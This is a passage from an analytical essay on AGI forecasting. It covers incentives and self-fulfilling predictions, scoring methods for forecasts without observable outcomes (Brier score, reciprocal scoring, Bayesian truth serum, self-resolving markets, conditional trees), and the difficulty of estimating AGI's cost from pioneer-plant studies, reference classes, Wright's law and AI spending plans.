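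Money and reputation can affect even sincere forecasts. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon can help a company leader raise money and hire staff. Researchers who warn of danger can also gain from short timelines, because urgent problems attract grants and readers. Sceptics have reputations to protect too. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in 2025 that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, but Schmidt now looks closer to the truth.

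Prediction markets are meant to correct for incentives by making people lose money when they are wrong, but Sarma and colleagues point out that few people trade on AGI questions, because their money may be tied up for decades, and that somebody with a large stake in an AI company could therefore move the price cheaply. A public record is a better check, at least on executives. Amodei's claim about code and Musk's about superhuman AI had dates, so people could see that neither had come true on time.

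Forecasters also influence one another. Sarma and colleagues call surveys, markets and models based on computing power independent methods, and consider it a robust signal that all three have moved towards earlier dates. But in the same review they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If survey respondents, Metaculus members and modellers all read the same blogs and react to the same new AI model, their agreement should count for less than three independent findings would. They could still all be right, since the new AI model is real evidence.

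### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about technology can affect the outcome it predicts by changing what engineers do. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. The industry kept close to that rate for decades, and Moore's law became one of the best-known successful forecasts in computing.

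Moore's law held partly because people believed it. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's remark that such a law becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies know they will fall behind if they don't keep pace with it. The American semiconductor industry wrote the law into its planning documents. A company designing a chip for sale in four years could assume that its suppliers would have the necessary equipment ready by then, and the suppliers built the equipment because they expected such orders.

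The long wait for fusion power shows that believing in a technology is not enough to produce it. A shared forecast can bring an achievable goal closer by coordinating the people working on it, but it doesn't show that the goal is achievable.

A widely believed short timeline for AGI could be partly self-fulfilling. Investors would pay for more chips, talented people would move into the field, and AGI might arrive earlier than if everyone had expected it in 2060. If the main obstacle is a missing idea, the extra money may make much less difference. If the investment does bring AGI forward, a forecaster who predicted the early date deserves some credit for foresight, but the investors who acted on the forecast also helped make it true.

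Officials who take a forecast of AGI by 2030 seriously may also restrict the largest training runs, which could prevent AGI from arriving by then. Grace avoids part of this problem by asking survey respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their dates for HLMI don't include the chance that a government will intervene. Most public forecasts don't make this assumption.

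## Scoring forecasts whose outcome may never be observed

The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold learned the outcome in July 2025. People who forecast AGI may wait decades to learn the outcome, or never learn it. Ordinary scoring requires a known outcome, so economists and psychologists have designed several methods that each use a substitute for it.

### The Brier score

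The most common score for probability forecasts is the one the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

(q − o)²,

where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose again that one forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 30%.

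| Forecast | Score if AGI arrives by 2030 | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Each forecaster wins in one column, so nobody can rank them without knowing which column is the real one.

The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, she expects to score

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

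Her report doesn't affect the last term, and the squared difference is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 60%, she expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 60%, 0.25 from reporting 50% and 0.40 from reporting 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Brier score to compare groups of AI agents and contrasts it with trading profits, which also depend on timing, bet size and the trader's appetite for risk.

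The guarantee can fail when only the top few contestants win a prize. Someone who has to beat hundreds of others may do better by gambling on an extreme forecast.

### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

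Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other doesn't obviously lead them to the truth. In the paper's example, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all do serious modelling and say 500 million. Each is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if two of them know the third always does the work, and they expect serious work to lead everyone to the same number, only 500 million can win.

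Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they have to coordinate without talking. AGI forecasters have easier Schelling points, such as Metaculus's published median forecast for weakly general AI, which someone trying to guess another group's answer could copy.

In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the oil price and new Covid cases in India. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group knew that the organisers would draw its winners by lot.

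| Group | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 |
| Scored against the panel | −0.52 |
| Scored against the outcome | −0.53 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. On this measure, the people who predicted the panel did about as well as those who predicted the outcome. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the outcome group did slightly better. Both groups beat the control group on both measures.

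The result is encouraging about effort, but the superforecasters' own prizes depended on what happened at the end of June, which gave the panel a reason to be accurate that AGI forecasting lacks. The experiment doesn't show whether a panel would stay accurate if its members were also trying only to match another panel. Because only five people in each group won prizes, even the group scored on outcomes had some reason to gamble.

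The second experiment was closer to the real problem. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American Covid deaths with and without each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. They earned bonuses only for matching the other team's predictions. The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of their ranking, including the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to their top-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

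The forecasters' pooled median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by late September. We shouldn't make too much of two related misses, especially since the 2020 total was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile. But their bonuses didn't depend on how accurately they predicted the death toll.

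Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what they know. If a forecaster has read something that the other team hasn't, she can expect a better score by ignoring it, because she is predicting the forecasts of people who don't know about it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). This argument works for an obscure article but not for an AI company's confidential results, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding. In a survey after the Covid tournament, 7 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

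### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, published a scoring method for survey questions that have no answer key. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, state the score for an answer as

log(share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it).

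An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. The score also rewards people for accurately predicting how common each answer will be.

Suppose an organiser asks 100 researchers whether they expect AGI by 2035. Forty say yes, and each of them predicts that 50% of the group will say yes. Sixty say no, and each of them predicts that 25% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is 0.5^0.4 × 0.25^0.6 = 0.33 for yes and 0.5^0.4 × 0.75^0.6 = 0.64 for no. With natural logarithms, the scores are

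- yes: log(0.40 / 0.33) = +0.19
- no: log(0.60 / 0.64) = −0.06

The minority answer wins because the group underestimated how many people would give it.

A researcher who expects no AGI by 2035 has to answer before she knows the result. She thinks 75% of the group will say no, and she expects the researchers who disagree with her to predict a lower share, which will pull the average prediction below 75%. She therefore expects "no" to be surprisingly common. Someone who believes the opposite can reason the same way about "yes", so each of them expects to score best by telling the truth.

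Prelec's proof assumes that everyone starts with the same belief about how opinions are distributed and then updates it by Bayes' rule, treating their own opinion as evidence. People who give the same answer should therefore make identical predictions. The sample must also be large enough that no single person affects the result, and each respondent must expect the others to answer honestly. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions and acknowledge that the method has other equilibria in which people don't tell the truth.

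In one experiment on truth-serum scoring, researchers asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, without telling them that 24 were invented. Some participants earned ten cents for every item they claimed to know. When the researchers offered $25 to each person whose truth-serum score was in the top third, participants claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than the control group did, and about as many of the real ones, even if they were also paid ten cents per item.

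So the method can make people more honest even when its assumptions are false. But dishonesty is only part of the problem with AGI timelines. A truth serum might reveal that an executive expects AGI later than he says in public, if the payment were large enough to matter to him. We can't use it to check whether the forty researchers who sincerely expect AGI by 2035 are right.

Prelec and two colleagues later used the same pair of questions to look for correct answers instead of honest ones. For example, many people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it isn't also tend to know that others get it wrong, so the correct answer is more common than the group predicts. This works because a minority knows the fact, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about the date of AGI.

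### Markets that close without an outcome

In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that can pay out without anyone observing the event:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and posts a new probability.
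2. After every forecast, a random draw closes the market with a small fixed probability.
3. The final forecast takes the place of the outcome.
4. The organiser pays a flat fee to the last few people, whose number is k, and pays everyone else for moving the market towards the final forecast.

If a forecaster moves the probability from q₀ to q and the final forecast is r, she earns

r log(q / q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

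Suppose a forecaster raises the market's probability from 30% to 40%. She gains 0.067 if the market closes at 50% and loses 0.022 if it closes at 30%.

The market closes at random because the last forecaster determines everyone else's pay. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls her "extremely powerful" and considers the random close a clever way to stop her from using that power, since she doesn't know she is last. The people just before her get a flat fee because they could otherwise exaggerate to pull the final forecast towards their own, then be paid for agreeing with it. If at least k more people add their own information after a forecaster, she has too little influence to profit from exaggerating. An organiser who wants 40 scored forecasters on average and sets k at 10 would close the market with probability 1/50 after each forecast.

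Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if k is large enough. In other words, a forecaster who expects everyone else to be honest does best by being honest too. The proof relies on five assumptions:

- forecasters are perfectly rational, don't mind risk, and know this about each other;
- they share the same prior, the probabilities they start with before seeing any evidence;
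- different evidence always leads a forecaster to a different probability, so others can work out what she saw;
- once the true outcome is given, one forecaster's evidence says nothing more about another's;
- no one's evidence is nearly worthless or nearly conclusive.

AGI forecasters violate at least two of these conditions. Two forecasters who start from K values of 50 and 3000 in Davidson's formula don't share a prior. Forecasters who have all studied METR's graph don't have independent evidence, because any fault in the graph will mislead all of them. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets also need independent evidence to guarantee honesty. But an ordinary market eventually pays out on the event, so a trader who spots a shared mistake can still profit from it.

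Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), this can pay at least as well as honesty in the original peer-prediction method, which pays people based on how well their answers predict someone else's. The self-resolving market improves on this because a forecaster who repeats the previous number doesn't move the market and so earns nothing.

There is little evidence on how people would behave in a self-resolving market, and Srinivasan and colleagues called experiments the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes an earlier market on whether scientific findings would replicate. It predicted 75% of the results correctly, and the organisers settled it at its final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders thought they were in an ordinary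 market, so the review rightly doesn't count this as evidence for self-resolving ones. The review compares a market that settles at its own closing price to a bubble with no underlying value.

The 2026 papers mostly propose new designs. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market that settles at random, with the probability of "yes" equal to the final price. Its empirical support is an informal argument based on a conventional market. *Evidence Markets* (2026) would let people submit evidence with or without placing a bet. *Save 2050* (2026) would score long-range forecasts periodically, using nearer-term indicators and the consensus of later forecasters until the real outcome is known.

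### When everyone makes the same mistake

Reciprocal scoring, the truth serum and self-resolving markets all base payments only on what participants report, so they don't penalize an error that every participant shares. Suppose every forecaster expects AGI in 2035 but it will arrive in 2060. Reciprocal scoring would award the full prize for an answer of 2035 and count an answer of 2060 as 25 years off the median. If all hundred researchers in the truth-serum survey said yes and predicted that everyone else would too, each would score log(1/1), or zero, whatever happened in 2035.

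The theory behind reciprocal scoring assumes that forecasters don't share a bias. In Karger and colleagues' model, each forecaster receives an estimate that may be too high or too low but is right on average. If we added the same error to everyone's estimate, each forecast and the group's average would move by the same amount. The prize would stay the same because it depends on the distance between them.

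In reply, Karger and colleagues would choose forecasters with excellent records, so that a contestant who bets on the others being biased will usually lose. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the last forecaster has seen so much information that her forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth. In their theory, a lone dissenter can still influence later forecasters, who work out what she must know and update on it. In practice, later forecasters might just assume that she is wrong.

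The Olympiad question shows that forecasters with a good record can still be badly wrong. A forecaster who matched the superforecasters' median of 2.3% would have received a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and one who matched the experts' 8.6% would have received 0.84. Both groups underestimated AI on several tests, so an organiser who used either as the panel would have rewarded people for repeating its mistakes.

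The choice of panel also affects the answer. AGI researchers tend to give earlier dates than other people, so contestants who had to match them would do the same. The better defence of these methods is that the alternative is often no scoring at all, and the unscored control group in the 2021 experiment was less accurate. The methods are useful for getting people to think hard and report what they believe, but they can't show that the group is right.

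### Milestones that come sooner

Forecasters can still use ordinary scoring if they apply it to a different question. For *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 report for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts which nearer events would most change their view of a distant one. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events and the probabilities that connect them to the distant outcome.

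Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2040. As a milestone, she chooses AI completing month-long software projects without help by the end of 2028. She thinks this has a 70% chance of happening if AGI is coming by 2040 and a 30% chance if it isn't. Her probability for the milestone is therefore

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46.

If AI reaches the milestone, Bayes' rule raises her probability of AGI by 2040 to 0.28 / 0.46, or 61%. If it doesn't, her probability falls to 0.12 / 0.54, or 22%.

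She can use the Brier score, where lower is better, to measure how much the milestone question would improve her AGI forecast. With a forecast of 40%, she expects a score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240 on the AGI question. Once she knows whether AI has reached the milestone, she expects 0.203 on average. If she had chosen an easier milestone, which AI had a 98% chance of reaching if AGI is coming and a 95% chance if it isn't, her expected score would improve only to 0.239. Before rounding, the first milestone improves her expected score about 26 times as much as the second, although the second might get just as much news coverage.

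The institute ran its study of AI from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study's long-term question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, rather than when AGI would arrive. On Metaculus, the public can forecast that outcome, the four nearer events that the study found most informative, and the outcome given each of those events. The institute reported that the experts' questions resolving by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

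That figure came from superforecasters' own estimates of how much each answer would change their minds, so it shows that the interviews produced questions forecasters consider important. If forecasters are wrong about what a milestone implies, the answer to a question they rate as highly informative can still move their forecasts in the wrong direction.

Scoring the milestone forecasts won't reveal this error. Suppose a second forecaster also gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance, but thinks the software milestone has a 46% chance whether or not AGI is coming. Both forecasters give the milestone 46%, so they will receive the same Brier score whatever happens. But if AI reaches the milestone, the first forecaster will raise their AGI forecast to 61%, while the second will stay at 40%. Only whether AGI arrives by 2040 could provide evidence about which of them understood the connection, and that single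 outcome would provide little.

Moravec's forecast of supercomputer speeds would have scored well in 2010, but he was wrong about what those speeds meant for AI.

Conditional trees at least show where people disagree about AGI. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people borrow the structure of someone else's tree and fill in their own probabilities. Two people could then compare their trees to see whether they expect different events or draw different conclusions from the same events.

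Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest also scoring people on how well they predict which questions other forecasters will judge informative. This would give people a reason to think carefully about the links, but it would again reward agreement. If most forecasters overrated a milestone, those who said so would score worse. Karger and his coauthors argue that the work would be worth doing even if its benefits were modest and reached only one to five years ahead.

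## Estimating the cost of a system nobody has built

People who forecast the cost of AGI have the same difficulty as people who forecast its date, because there is no final bill to compare with the estimate. They also mean different things by "cost". Someone who says that AGI will cost a trillion dollars could be talking about any of these:

- the final training run, which is the computing that produces the finished model;
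- everything that leads up to that run, including salaries, failed experiments, data centres and power plants;
- the price of an hour of the finished system's work;
- losses that fall on other people, such as workers who lose their jobs or households whose electricity bills rise.

These amounts can differ greatly for the same system. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said this excluded its earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared it with the billions American companies were spending on whole research programmes. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Most of that went on research and development, and only a minority of the research compute went into the final training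 runs of released models.

A company's accounts won't establish what AGI cost, because accounting rules treat most research spending as an expense in the year it occurs but spread the cost of a data centre over several years. Cost forecasts also usually omit losses to outsiders, because nobody is billed for them, so a system that is cheap to train and run could still be very expensive for society.

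### Pioneer plants

Engineers have often had to estimate the cost of something nobody has built. In the 1970s, estimates for plants that would turn coal or shale into liquid fuel kept rising, and the US Department of Energy paid RAND to find out why. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected confidential data from 34 companies on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America. Most used some technology that no one had yet used at commercial scale. The researchers divided each of the 106 usable cost estimates, which covered 40 of the plants, by the plant's final cost.

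| When the company made the estimate | Range engineers usually expected, as a share of final cost | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| During research | 60–140% | 49% |
| Second stage | 70–130% | 62% |
| Third stage | 80–120% | 78% |
| Fourth stage | 90–110% | 83% |
| With detailed engineering complete | 95–105% | 93% |

Engineers expected their estimates to become more accurate as they learned more, and the estimates did. They also expected to overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them, but on average their estimates were too low at every stage. The typical plant cost roughly twice its earliest estimate, although that figure is less certain than the others because only seven of the 106 estimates came from the research stage.

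Companies tended to blame inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. Merrow and colleagues found that such outside causes, together with changes in what the plant was meant to produce, accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall. They had already removed these effects from the figures in the table.

Most of the remaining error came from unproven technology and from poor project definition, meaning that the company had done little engineering and knew little about the site. These two factors and a score for trouble with impurities explained 73% of the variation in how far estimates fell short. The figure rose to 83% in a model that also included the number of steps in the plant, the detail of the estimate, and an extra penalty for poor definition while the process was still in research.

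The model's published coefficients show how much these factors matter for two hypothetical plants, each with six process steps and a cost estimate of average detail. The first uses only proven technology, has no impurity problems and has a complete design. The model predicts that its estimate will be 101% of the final cost. The second spends half its budget on unproven steps, has moderate trouble with impurities, and is still in research with almost nothing settled about the site. The model predicts that its estimate will be about 44% of the final cost, so a plant expected to cost $1 billion would cost about $2.3 billion.

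AGI would be at the far end of both scales, since nobody has a design for it and nobody knows how much of the necessary technology is unproven. But it would be a mistake to put AGI into the equation, because Merrow and colleagues warned that their coefficients might not hold even for other process plants. Their sample also included only finished plants, since an abandoned project has no final cost to compare with its estimate. Even among the finished plants, 22 of the 43 with production records failed to reach 85% of their designed output in the second half of their first year.

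The general lesson probably applies more widely. An earlier RAND review, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), found that poor definition of the system, changes to it and new technology were among the main causes of error for every type of system it covered. The same research programme found that costs were severely underestimated for weapons and public works as well as energy plants.

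### The outside view

Merrow and colleagues corrected estimates by looking at the features of each project. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg recommends ignoring most of those features and looking at how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, calls this reference-class forecasting and describes three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
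2. Work out how the results of those projects varied.
3. Place the new project within that distribution.

He illustrates it with a story from psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped to write a school curriculum in Israel. The team guessed it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then tried to remember how long similar teams had taken. About 40% had never finished, and none he could think of had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools hardly used the result.

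According to Flyvbjerg's records of 172 completed road projects, a planner who estimates that a motorway will cost £100 million would need to budget £115 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and £132 million for an 80% chance. On average, roads cost 20% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and railways 45% more. These errors had not shrunk in seventy years. Better data and methods should have reduced them if bad data or poor methods were the cause, so Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement by promoters who want their projects funded.

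The British government adopted the method in 2004. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among later users, and quotes Kahneman calling the method "the single most important piece of advice" on forecasting accuracy. Kahneman's praise is less independent than it looks, because Flyvbjerg had used the same phrase in his 2006 paper.

The method suits part of what AI companies are building. Companies have built and equipped data centres before, so somebody could collect records of how much earlier ones cost. AGI is much harder to place in a reference class, and Flyvbjerg acknowledges that one is difficult to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. His nearest category is the development of IT systems, for which the recommended increase is 10% to 200%, with no probabilities attached. That would turn an estimate of $100 billion into a range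 of $110 billion to $300 billion, assuming that the system works.

An AI company can set a budget, train a model until the money runs out and release whatever it has, whereas the owner of a half-finished refinery usually has to keep paying until it works. The company's spending may match its estimate even if the model falls far short of AGI, so keeping to its budgets doesn't show that it knows what AGI will cost.

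The incentives differ too. A city that wants a railway has a reason to make it look cheap. AI companies also compete for money, but an enormous budget can attract investors and discourage rivals, so we can't assume their estimates are too low just because railway planners' estimates are.

### Wright's law

Once a product exists, its cost often falls in a regular way as manufacturers make more of it. The pattern is called Wright's law, after a 1936 study of aeroplanes:

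cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n⁻ᵇ,

where n is the total number made so far and b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by the same fraction, 2⁻ᵇ. Suppose the first unit costs $100 million and b is 0.322, which makes that fraction 0.8. The second unit costs $80 million, the fourth $64 million and the eighth $51 million. After ten doublings, the 1,024th costs about $11 million. If each doubling saved only 10%, it would cost $35 million.

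*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested forecasts from Wright's law on 51 products and technologies. The forecasts were about as accurate as those made by assuming that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, because cumulative output usually grows at a steady rate. If output doubles every two years, a 20% saving per doubling is the same as a 20% saving every two years. The two methods' forecasts differ only when somebody plans to change the rate of production, for example with a subsidy. Wright's law is then more useful, provided that experience really causes the savings. Some of the causation may run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

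Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes by a typical amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up instead of cancelling out. In the simplest version, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m),

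where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true trend. Real shocks tend to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction that makes the expected errors larger.

In the transistor data, the cost fell by about 40% a year and K was 0.24. With ten years of data, the simple formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.3 one year ahead and 2.9 ten years ahead. The ten-year forecast is still very informative, because the trend predicts a fall of nearly 150-fold over that period.

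Farmer and Lafond checked their method by making thousands of forecasts as if from various past dates. It worked reasonably well, but they tested it only on the 53 technologies, out of 66, whose costs were clearly falling. Nuclear electricity was one of the 13 they left out. Its cost in the United States had risen two- or threefold since the 1950s, while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of more than 2,000. For decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Someone comparing the two technologies in 1960 would have had little data for predicting which would get cheaper.

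None of this helps estimate the cost of a first AGI. Wright's law starts from the cost of the first unit and calculates the cost of every later unit as a multiple of it. If one person thinks the first AGI will cost $10 billion and another thinks $1 trillion, their estimates for the thousandth will still differ by a factor of a hundred, even if they agree on b. They also can't measure b, because that requires the costs of several units.

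It isn't clear what would count as a unit. A company that has trained a model can copy it for almost nothing, whereas a second aeroplane needs nearly as much metal and labour as the first. The unit might instead be an hour of the system's work, whose price could fall as customers buy more hours, but there will be no such price until AGI exists.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer models

People can project the price of something that AI already does. They choose a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and track the lowest price at which any company offers it. Companies mostly charge by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI looked at several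 tests in 2025 and found that the price of a given score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At a Stanford seminar in May 2024, the interviewer suggested that GPT-3 had cost $100 million and GPT-4 $400 million, and asked Altman whether the cost of each new model would keep multiplying. He replied "Probably", according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024).

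These trends are compatible because the falling one is the price of matching an old model, while the rising one is the cost of beating every existing model. A forecaster estimating the cost of the first AGI should give more weight to the rising trend. The falling trend is more useful for guessing how quickly AGI would become affordable afterwards.

It is harder to say whether AI is getting cheaper for its users. Newer models often work through a problem at length before answering and use far more tokens, so a user can pay less per token and more per job. The cost of a completed task is roughly

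(price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking each attempt) / success rate.

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens on a task and succeeds half the time. A newer one costs $2 per million, uses a million tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. Counting only tokens, each completed task costs an average of 40 cents with the older model and $2.50 with the newer one, even though the price per token has fallen by four fifths. If a person also has to spend $10 worth of time checking each attempt, the average rises to $20.40 with the older model and $15 with the newer one. Including the cost of checking can therefore change which model is cheaper.

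Cost estimates also depend on whether the task stays the same. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that a new OpenAI model had scored 90.5% on the first version of its test, at $11.64 a task. A year earlier, a preview of another OpenAI model had scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 a task. The cost per task fell nearly 400-fold, for a slightly better score. But as models improve, people give them longer jobs, so total bills can rise even while each individual job gets cheaper.

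### OpenAI's growing plan

During 2026, the reported figure for OpenAI's planned spending on compute up to 2030 rose from about $600 billion to $750 billion (25%), and then to $856 billion (14%), a total increase of 43%.

This looks like the early history of a pioneer plant, but a larger plan isn't the same as an overrun. A family that builds four bedrooms instead of three will pay more even if the builder's estimate was perfect. To account for such changes, Merrow and colleagues adjusted nine of their estimates to match the plant the company eventually built. Doing the same for OpenAI would require knowing how much computing power each of the three totals was meant to buy.

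IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $80 billion. At that price, $600 billion would buy 7.5 gigawatts and $856 billion would buy 10.7. The whole increase could come from a plan to buy 3.2 more gigawatts, or OpenAI might still want 7.5 gigawatts and expect to pay $114 billion for each. Only the second explanation would resemble the cost growth that Merrow and colleagues measured, but the totals fit both. The calculation is rough because OpenAI rents much of its capacity.

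The totals are also not estimates of the price of AGI. They include compute for answering customers' questions, so they may have risen because OpenAI expects more customers. They would also be more than the company needed for AGI if it got there in 2027, and too little if it took until 2040.

The exact figure deserves little trust, because a plan that grew by two fifths in less than a year could change again, in either direction. In November 2025, Altman had spoken of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That figure and the later $600 billion cover different periods, so the difference between them doesn't show that OpenAI cut its plans by more than half.

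### "I don't care"

At the Stanford seminar, the interviewer said that OpenAI had burned $520 million the year before and asked Altman whether this worried him. He replied that he didn't care whether the company burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year. Journalists repeated the remark as a sign of recklessness. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*, wrote that Altman believed "any cost is justified".

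Altman had attached two conditions. OpenAI had to stay on course to create far more value for society than it spent, and it had to find a way to pay its bills. Hetzner quoted the second condition but left out the first. With both included, the remark is much less reckless but also nearly trivial, since hardly anyone objects to spending $50 billion on something that is worth far more and that the spender can afford. The dispute is over whether AGI will meet those conditions, and Altman didn't offer an estimate.

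Krishna offered an estimate on the *Decoder* podcast in late 2025, as Fortune (2025) reports. He said companies might build about 100 gigawatts of capacity in total, which at $80 billion per gigawatt would cost $8 trillion. They would need about $800 billion of profit a year just to pay the interest, and he saw "no way" that they would earn it.

His multiplication is correct, but the interest on $8 trillion is $800 billion only at a rate of 10%. At 5%, it would be $400 billion. He also slightly understated his own case by saying that one company's 20 to 30 gigawatts would cost $1.5 trillion, when his price per gigawatt gives $1.6 trillion to $2.4 trillion.

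A larger omission also makes his case look weaker. He counts the interest but not the $8 trillion itself, which companies also have to recover. Briefly's *IBM CEO says there is 'no way' spending trillions on AI*, a digest of press coverage, quotes Krishna saying that the equipment has to pay for itself within five years, after which "you've got to throw it away and refill it". Repaying $8 trillion in equal instalments over five years would cost about $2.1 trillion a year at 10% interest, or $1.85 trillion at 5%. If the equipment lasted ten years, it would cost $1.3 trillion a year at 10%. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year by July 2026.

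Even so, "no way" is too strong. According to Business Chief's *IBM CEO*, Krishna used today's costs "because anything in the future is speculative". That is a reasonable way to estimate a cost, but whether an investment pays back depends on future income, which is also speculative. The 100 gigawatts are a sum of announcements, many of which companies can cancel if customers don't appear. They can't cancel everything because, as Amodei has described, they have to order compute well before they know what they will earn.

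Krishna's view of the income probably follows from his view of AGI. Williams reports in *IBM's Krishna* that Krishna gives today's technology a near-zero chance of reaching AGI, although he doesn't consider AI a bubble and IBM continues to invest in it. $2 trillion is about 2% of the world economy's annual output, which is more than $100 trillion. Machines that could do most economically valuable work might earn that much, but somewhat better chatbots probably wouldn't. Anyone who disagrees with Krishna about AGI therefore has little reason to accept his conclusion about the spending.

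Krishna and Altman could also both be right, because Altman was talking about value to society and Krishna about returns to investors. If several companies built AGI and competed on price, customers might keep most of the benefit while the investors who paid for the data centres lost money. The value could also come too late for those investors. In the same talk, Altman said he could imagine building systems with the ability of a PhD in any field and seeing no change in global economic growth for years.

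### Ten conditions

The price of an AI system's work can also affect the forecast date, because some thresholds, including HLMI, require machines to be cheaper than people. A system that could do everything a lawyer does but cost $10,000 an hour would not qualify.

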